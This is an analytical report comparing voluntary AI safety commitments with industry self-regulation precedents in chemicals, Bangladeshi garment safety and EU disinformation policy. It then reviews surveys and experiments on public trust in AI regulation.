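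King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme made members' performance worse. When they compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference in relative emissions between members and non-members could have been due to chance. They were more confident that membership hadn't helped. They also suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good that comparing members with those companies would hide.

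The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Separating membership from the reasons for joining

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection effect more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole. If a company's New Jersey plant is under local pressure to clean up, joining costs the company less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Plants like the one in Louisiana show the effect of membership when the plant's own pollution isn't the reason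 for joining. The method would mislead if cleaner technology spread from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one, so they also ran estimates based on which firms had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

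In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for other plants, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the two groups. The draft's estimates of the harm were smaller than the published ones, at 7 to 9 per cent in some versions and zero in others, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But none of this work found that members cut pollution more because of their membership.

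The same two economists found that the programme did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at 0.66 accidents, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

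A likely explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own staff and wrecks its own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies' promises should be more reliable where the company would suffer from a failure. For example, a promise to guard a model against theft, which protects the developer's investment, should be more reliable than a promise to hold back a profitable model, which mainly protects other people.

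### Adding outside certification

Critics had long complained that no independent body checked the members. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners called again two years later, only a quarter of facilities could or would provide the information. In 2002 the association approved compulsory outside certification. Members had to start getting certified in 2005 and renew their certification every three years. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) recounts the calls and the move to certification.

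*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear average effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one at some plants.

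The reform strengthened the checks on companies, but it let the industry keep writing the rules and added no outside penalty. Auditors certified a company's management practices, so a company with orderly procedures could pass while its emissions stayed high. The Joint Commitment has the same weakness, because each company will set its own minimum standards.

Outside audits have a better record elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants improved their environmental performance after adopting ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Potoski and Prakash, who conducted one of the studies, argue that the standard's compulsory audits deter deliberate violations of the law, while its management rules help companies that break the law out of ignorance. In their account, the auditors help companies obey existing regulations. Auditors can do less where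 there is no regulation, as with most of the risks covered by the American AI commitments.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members also benefited from fewer planned workplace-safety inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the only kind not triggered by a recent accident or complaint, so inspectors were probably treating membership as a sign of good conduct. The European Commission has similarly promised more trust to companies that sign the GPAI Code. The record in chemicals is a reason to make companies earn that trust after they sign.

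King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute's members faced little economic competition, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement rests on a case study without a comparison group, but it is consistent with the failure of Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete more fiercely.

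The chemical studies were possible only because the law made plants publish their emissions. There is no comparable figure for the danger an AI model poses. This makes the precedent more worrying, because members of Responsible Care did no better on pollution than other companies even though anyone could look up their emissions.

### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, and the shops and bank on the lower floors stayed closed, but the factories called their workers in. Inspectors had recently audited two of those factories against a code of conduct that Western brands used. Anner writes in *Binding Power* (2018) that more than two decades of such private codes had left workers further down the supply chain with poor conditions and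 chronic violations of their rights.

Two new schemes followed within three months. Over 200 brands, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. A group of 29 mostly North American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compared the two schemes through 69 interviews and a reading of their rules.

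| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board on which brands are the largest group; unions only advise |
| What binds the brands | Binding arbitration, enforceable in their home courts | Payment of fees |
| Orders from Bangladesh | Brands must maintain them for two years | No commitment |
| When a worker may refuse to enter | The worker believes that the building is unsafe | There is "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life |
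| A factory that punishes a worker for raising safety concerns | Loses the business of every member brand | Each brand decides whether to keep buying |

The two schemes agreed on the same technical standards for buildings and form for inspection reports, and both published their findings. Their building rules were therefore similarly precise and were checked in much the same way. The schemes differed mainly in who drafted the rules and what could happen to a brand that broke them.

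### Repairs under the two schemes

PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse* reports that Accord inspectors found more than 130,000 problems in about 1,600 factories and ordered the temporary evacuation of 50. The Alliance covered 666 factories. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that by spring 2018, factories had fixed about 84 per cent of the problems under the Accord and 90 per cent under the Alliance. Among 754 factories the government was supervising, only 14 per cent had fixed more than half of their problems.

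The Alliance's final figure, in December 2018, was 93 per cent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The Accord had reached 89 per cent by April 2019, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government's Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord's Work* (2019). Campaign groups that had backed the Accord wrote that report while the government was trying to close the Accord's office, but the figure doesn't favour the Accord.

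On these numbers, the voluntary scheme did at least as well as the binding one, and someone who thinks legal force unnecessary could fairly cite them. There are several reasons for caution:

- **The Alliance copied its rival.** Donaghey and Reinecke found that comparisons with the Accord pushed the Alliance to accept commitments no brand had made before. Its results might have been worse if the Accord hadn't existed.
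- **Many factories supplied both.** The schemes recognised each other's audits in shared factories, so a repair might owe something to either.
- **The Alliance dropped more factories.** It had removed 178 by the end, while the much larger Accord had removed 114 by April 2019. If a repair rate leaves out the factories that a scheme has given up on, dropping the worst ones raises it.
- **Repairs aren't lives saved.** A lockable fire exit and a loose wire might each count as one problem.

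Removing a factory from a scheme also didn't close it. The Alliance inspected Anzir Apparels in 2014, found that it lacked a proper fire alarm and safe exits, and later dropped it for making too little progress. The factory shut in 2016, reopened to supply other customers and caught fire in March 2019. Clean Clothes Campaign found that half of the 114 factories the Accord had dropped were still open under the government's programme.

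The effect of the Accord's stronger terms is clearer in how workers and unions used them. Workers made 1,152 complaints through the Accord, compared with 18 through the government's system, which didn't guarantee anonymity. The unions also took two brands to arbitration, which nobody could have done under the Alliance. Both cases were settled, and the tribunal closed them in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The union federation IndustriALL announced that one brand, unnamed under the terms of its settlement, had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers.

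### Causes and costs

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment inside the Alliance. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees that include workers, but many factories had ignored this rule. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau had the Alliance enforce it first in a random half of 84 factories, through training and six months of close monitoring. Because the choice was random, earlier differences between the factories can't explain the result.

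Compliance and physical safety both improved a little in the factories under enforcement, and wages and jobs didn't suffer. The gains came mainly in factories that were already well managed, and by the last visit the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically clear. So a company-led scheme can change conduct when it enforces a rule, though it may have the least effect in badly managed factories, where improvement is most needed.

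Better recording can make injury counts rise even when workplaces are getting safer, and counts of AI incidents have the same problem. In Boudreau's study, visits to factory clinics fell by about 15 per cent, which suggests that workers were safer, but the number of officially recorded injuries rose slightly because factories recorded more minor ones. An official who looked only at the injury records would have thought the policy was failing.

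Both schemes could cut a factory off from many of its customers at once, which may explain their success better than the legal status of the brands' promises. Boudreau cites a study of Gap's suppliers in which failing an audit improved compliance when Gap also threatened to reduce orders. No buyer has comparable power over a frontier AI developer, although a large government customer might have some.

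Studies disagree about how much harm the reaction to Rana Plaza did. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares Bangladesh with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without that reaction. It finds that the reaction reduced the number of garment factories by 33.3 per cent by 2016 and garment jobs by 28.3 per cent by 2017. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used labour surveys and found much better working conditions and wages about 10 per cent higher. Both could be right if there were fewer garment jobs but the remaining ones were better. Neither study separates the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, and Bossavie and colleagues' estimate also includes the effect of a rise in the minimum wage.

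The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while 192 companies signed up to continue the Accord. The Accord's most useful feature for AI may be the legal claim it gave to unions, which represented the people at risk. None of the American AI commitments gives anyone outside the companies such a claim. The inspections would be harder to copy, because an engineer can measure the load on a cracked column, but nobody has an equally dependable test for whether a model will deceive its developer.

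### The EU's code on disinformation

The closest precedent for the GPAI Code is the EU's code on online disinformation. It began as self-regulation, became stricter, and was then linked to the Digital Services Act.

| | 2018 | 2022 | From July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Platforms and the advertising industry | The same groups, with fact-checkers, researchers and campaigners, under Commission guidance | The 2022 text, which the Commission and national regulators endorsed |
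| Precision | General promises in five areas | 44 commitments and 128 measures, with common indicators | Same measures, though companies choose which to sign |
| Checking | Companies' own reports | Reports every six months from the largest platforms, in a shared format | Yearly independent audits as well |
| Penalties | None | None in the code | Fines under the Act, if a failure also breaks the Act |

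Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version of the EU's disinformation code in autumn 2018. The Commission had convened a panel of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and consumer groups to advise on the text. The panel refused to endorse it, objecting that the code had no measurable objectives and "no compliance or enforcement tool".

Later assessments largely supported the panel's view. In 2020 Europe's media regulators, who had monitored the code for the Commission, reported that the platforms' data, particularly for individual countries, weren't detailed enough to verify what the platforms had done. In its own assessment that year, the Commission found that the code had made platforms somewhat more open but that they applied it unevenly. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code hadn't held platforms accountable.

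The 2022 version addressed many of these complaints. It had 34 initial signatories, and EU lawmakers were about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which would give the Commission power over the largest platforms. But Twitter's first report under the new code, in early 2023, had little data and contained nothing on its promises to work with fact-checkers. In May 2023 the company, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code.

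Twitter faced no penalty under the code for leaving, but the Act still applied to it from that August. When the Commission fined the company, now called X, in December 2025, two of the three grounds were an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, both of which the code also covered. A company that refuses to sign the GPAI Code is in a similar position.

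### Promises that shrank as the law approached

The platforms that stayed gave up many of their promises before the code gained legal weight. In January 2025 they had to declare which measures they would accept once it became an official code of conduct under the Act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, compared these declarations with those of 2022 and found that the large platforms had dropped about 31 per cent of the measures. Google told the Commission that it wouldn't build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and withdrew from its fact-checking commitments.

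The companies may have had reasons besides legal force for withdrawing promises. A separate EU regulation on political advertising was about to apply, which made some promises about it less necessary. Relations between the platforms and fact-checkers had also worsened in the United States, where Meta announced that month that it would end its fact-checking programme. But a company has an obvious motive to withdraw a promise just before auditors start checking it, and the timing of these withdrawals is consistent with that motive.

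This counts partly against the GPAI Code. Linking a code to a law can make companies' remaining promises more credible but also lead them to make fewer, and counting signatories would not reveal that loss. AI developers have already behaved similarly. Meta refused to sign, xAI accepted only one of the three chapters, and the drafters softened several provisions that companies had opposed.

The AI code has two advantages over the disinformation code. First, although a developer can choose which chapters to sign, it can't accept only some of the safety chapter's 32 measures. Second, the AI Act contains specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Digital Services Act instead requires large platforms to assess and reduce broad "systemic risks", which lets a platform argue that it can do so without fact-checkers.

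Disinformation is also hard to measure, so this case resembles AI more than the other two do. Most of the code's indicators count a platform's actions, such as removing accounts. The number of removals can rise because the platform is working harder or because there are more fake accounts. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the large platforms' reports for the first half of 2024 and found serious gaps, including claims outsiders couldn't verify.

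In 2023 the company TrustLab tried to measure disinformation directly by searching six platforms for topics associated with it in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It found that such content was easiest to find on X. But X had been cutting its moderation staff for months and may have left the code for the same reasons, so this doesn't show that leaving made X worse. AI researchers would face the same difficulty if a developer abandoned its commitments and then had more accidents.

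### How much regulators' attention matters

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, suggests why some companies keep such promises and others don't. The study covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of the facilities that accepted this offer later complied better with the law.

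Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Facilities that had committed without an explicit threat of punishment also followed through more often, perhaps because managers who volunteer are more likely to believe in what they are doing. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

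The finding about threats need not contradict the race models, in which a pledge works because a penalty backs it. Those models assume that someone detects every breach, and heavy inspection makes detection likely. A regulator can inspect often without threatening a particular company into signing.

Clean Air Act inspectors could draw on emission limits and decades of experience in measuring pollution. The AI Office must rely much more on tests that developers design and run, so it would probably learn less from the same number of inspections. If Short and Toffel's result holds for AI, the Commission's plan to trust signatories more and question them less could weaken the code, because companies seem to keep their promises best when officials keep checking on them.

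## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Most people will never inspect an AI developer, so their trust in a pledge or code depends on what they have heard about it and what they think of companies and governments in general. Surveys record whom people want in charge of AI, and experiments show what changes their minds. Neither can establish that a company is trustworthy, because people's trust can be misplaced.

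### Whom people want in charge of AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran it with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Respondents said whether they agreed that each of five bodies or arrangements should regulate AI.

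| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 9% |
| Co-regulation by industry, government and existing regulators | 71% | 12% |
| The government, existing regulators or both | 69% | 14% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 15% |

Co-regulation, the option closest to the GPAI Code, got slightly more support than regulation by industry. But most people agreed with every option, so the answers mainly show that people want somebody to regulate AI, not which option they would choose if they could have only one.

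The team also asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In advanced economies, 64 per cent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies and 58 per cent in their government. For universities and healthcare institutions, the figure was 78 per cent or more. These figures seem high partly because they include "moderate" confidence. Only 30 per cent had high confidence in the technology companies, and 26 per cent in the government.

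In November 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed UK adults from its probability-based panel (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*), with a sample of 3,513 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent chose an independent regulator and 58 per cent chose the companies developing AI when asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely. Respondents under 45 leaned towards companies and those over 55 towards a regulator.

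People can hold a company responsible without trusting it. In the same survey, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a seriously harmful product. The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 51 per cent didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84 per cent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. It also reports that 89 per cent thought independent regulation was important, which may be because people doubt both companies and the government.

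British support for a stronger public body continued into 2026. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found that 78 per cent of respondents wanted the government's AI Security Institute or a similar body to have "real powers" to make AI safe. The statement was easy to support because it mentioned no drawbacks.

Americans are doubtful about how both companies and the government handle AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calculates net trust by subtracting the share of people who distrust an institution from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14 for using AI responsibly, and the federal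 government scored lower.

In a Gallup survey of US adults, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72 per cent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48 per cent for the government and 37 per cent for the company itself. The survey didn't ask whether people would still consider the experts independent if the company hired them, as companies do under the Joint Commitment.

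### How wording changes the answer

In the same Gallup survey, support for self-regulation depended heavily on how it was described. Asked who should make the rules for AI, 53 per cent of American respondents said companies should work together on a shared set, while only 16 per cent said each company should be allowed to make its own. Both options are forms of self-regulation, since neither gives outsiders a role.

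Part of the 37-point gap probably reflects a real difference, since shared rules make it harder for one company to choose laxer standards than its rivals. But the appealing words "work together" and "shared" may also have raised support. The Seoul commitments fit either description, because the companies agreed on a common text and then each wrote its own safety framework. So we can't tell from the survey whether public support for them is closer to 53 per cent or 16 per cent.

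A question that mentions a trade-off is more informative. Gallup also asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80 per cent said yes. These respondents may still object if slower development means going without something they use every day.

### Changes since 2023

In repeated surveys, Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose and then fell. The share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share fell to 27 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 per cent.

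The figures don't show that the White House commitments of July 2023 caused the rise, or that companies caused the fall by weakening their pledges. The question covers every business that uses AI, and most of these have promised nothing to any government. Most respondents also probably know little about the commitments. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, and voluntary codes are presumably even less familiar.

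People can be confident in rules they know nothing about. In that survey, 43 per cent thought current laws were adequate to make AI use safe. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 26 per cent thought the laws adequate without being aware of any. Gillespie and colleagues found that belief in safeguards, combined with confidence in institutions, predicted trust in AI much more strongly than expected benefits or perceived risks did. But trusting AI may itself lead people to assume that the laws are adequate, so the link doesn't show that better laws would raise trust.

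In the United States, confidence in the government as a regulator seems to depend on which party holds the presidency. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. An arrangement that relies on the White House, as the Joint Commitment does, could therefore lose much of its supporters' trust at the next election even if the companies' conduct did not change.

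Support for rules is less partisan than trust in the people who enforce them. In the Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. In Britain, about seven in ten people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and NatCen found this view across the political spectrum.

### Experiments on who writes the rules

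No published experiment appears to have compared a company's pledge with a jointly drafted code. The nearest is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

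- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose government-written rules only about 3 points more often than those written by technology firms.

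These averages include the roughly 43 per cent of pairs in which both proposals had the same author. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the government's proposal won about 53 per cent of the time when the authors differed, and that safety proposals beat innovation proposals about 61 per cent of the time.

The preference for government also varied by country and area of use. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. People preferred government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference on workplace rules.

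The experiment gives defenders of self-regulation some support for concluding that the public cares about what rules aim to do and not much about who writes them. But it tested only authorship, not enforcement, which is the main difference between the GPAI Code and the American pledges. Respondents didn't learn who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach, and they may have assumed that both kinds of regulation would have legal force. The researchers also offered no option written by government and companies together.

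Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI. A company that gained public trust might therefore face as much demand for regulation as before.

### Certification in surveys and experiments

Certification and outside audits are more popular in surveys than their effects in experiments would suggest. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 74 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party assured it. This was the lowest figure for any of the eight safeguards listed. The highest was 86 per cent, for the right to keep one's data out of the system.

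Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested how people react to such assurances. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank, and divided them into four groups:

- The first had an AI adviser with no information about its quality.
- The second had an AI adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased.
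- The third had an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it would take account of their preferences.
- The fourth had a certified human adviser.

The kind of assurance had almost no effect on how much people trusted their adviser. Participants then learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed, which changed their trust substantially.

People's behaviour may have differed from their stated trust. Trust ratings barely differed, but the median investment was €65,000 with the mathematically proven adviser, compared with €50,000. Tausch and colleagues present the difference in investment only as a description of their sample, so it may be due to chance. The money was also imaginary, so the investment is a weak measure of behaviour.

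Earlier research on certificates has had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and a 2016 study in which seals on shopping websites increased it. One explanation is that labels increase trust only when it is below a certain level. If so, an audit might increase trust in a little-known developer more than in a familiar one, but this is untested for AI safety audits.

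The response to good and bad news is worrying for AI safety. One successful investment is poor evidence that an adviser is good, because a reckless adviser can get lucky. Similarly, a developer that takes serious risks could become widely trusted after a few years without a disaster.

People seem to care who issues AI labels when they think about labels at length. In the interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular choice of issuer was an unbiased outside authority. One interviewee wanted "something centralized" so that not everyone could make up their own label. But interviewees also worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users, who might then never look at the label.

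### Whether taking part raises trust

The EU consulted around a thousand people on its code, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether knowing this makes people trust the code more. Surveys show that many people feel left out of decisions about AI. In the 2024 British survey, 50 per cent said these decisions didn't reflect their views and values, and 27 per cent said they did. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a separate poll of more than 2,000 UK adults. Many respondents wanted the public to have a greater voice, and only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

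People can want a say in AI safety without wanting primary responsibility for it. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for AI safety, 58 per cent of people across the UK chose a regulator, while about 30 per cent of people in England chose an independent committee with citizen involvement. The committee was more popular in Northern Ireland, at 48 per cent, but the sample there was small.

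An older experiment suggests that consultation can make a process seem fairer even when it changes nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

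If AI policy works the same way, a drafting process could win goodwill from participants without letting them influence the text. Campaigners the EU's organisers consulted late were harder to satisfy than the students, perhaps because they knew the subject well and had spent months on it. Most of the public didn't take part, and hearing that others did may have much less effect than having a say oneself.

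### Trust after a publicised failure

The best evidence on how long a loss of trust lasts comes from telecommunications. In September 2025 an outage at the Australian telephone company Optus affected calls to triple zero, the emergency number. Roy Morgan (2025), a polling company that regularly asks Australians which brands they trust and distrust, found that in October Optus was the country's most distrusted brand and telecommunications became the most distrusted industry. As with American chemical companies after Bhopal, one company's failure seems to have damaged its rivals' reputations.

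In Roy Morgan's survey of 17,310 people, Optus was still the most distrusted brand on average over the 12 months to March 2026. It had last held that position in September 2024. A 12-month average can't show whether trust had begun to recover by March. Australian law already required telephone companies to carry emergency calls, so legal duties don't protect a company's reputation once it fails to meet them. They might still help its reputation recover if people see the law working, but the survey doesn't test this.

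A similar before-and-after comparison for OpenAI would have to allow for a decline in trust that began before the Medicare breach was widely known. Information Age's *Australians may love GenAI but we don’t trust it* reported that the company fell seven places in the survey to March 2026 and entered Australia's 20 most distrusted brands for the first time. On 24 August, Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow* reported a further rise in distrust of OpenAI. The breach became widely known a month later, when the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

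The breach may also take time to show up in the figures. If trust in a company fell by 12 points in one month and stayed at the lower level, a 12-month average would have fallen by only 3 points after three months.

No published survey appears to isolate the effect of the summer's incidents on trust in AI companies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the third wave of a survey that began in October 2024. Researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern universities questioned US adults for this wave between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. The survey has had only three waves in nearly two years, so a change in trust could have many causes besides the breach. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people shortly before and after an incident and comparing those who had heard of it with those who hadn't.

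Experiments with robots give some idea of how a new promise affects trust after a failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which breaking a promise reduced trust in a robot more than failing again after a simpler response, and evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also warns that promises can backfire after repeated failures, and cites a study in which users trusted a robot more when it tried to repair the fault, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

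People may judge companies differently from robots, since a company has motives and a robot's mistake usually looks like a technical fault. But if the result also applies to companies, a developer that responds to every accident with another pledge could become less trusted than one that promises little and fixes the problem.

### Businesses, campaigners and regulators

Customers who buy AI for an organisation have more reason than the general public to study a developer's commitments, but no survey appears to show whether they prefer companies that signed the GPAI Code. Some evidence suggests that they want more than company promises. Parker, who argues for stricter regulation, cites a study in which a large majority of British family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also notes that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from their corporate policies.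 This is closer to behaviour than a survey answer, because an insurer that excludes a risk gives up the premiums for covering it.

The evidence from civil society groups that helped draft the code consists of statements by individual organisations. Partnership on AI was satisfied with the final text, while other groups complained about access. Groups with strong opinions are more likely to speak publicly, so these statements can't show what most participants think.

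Regulators' trust is easier to see in their actions. The European Commission has repeatedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions even though both signed the whole code, which suggests that its trust depends on more than a signature. American workplace-safety inspectors planned fewer inspections of Responsible Care companies, so they seem to have relied more on membership.
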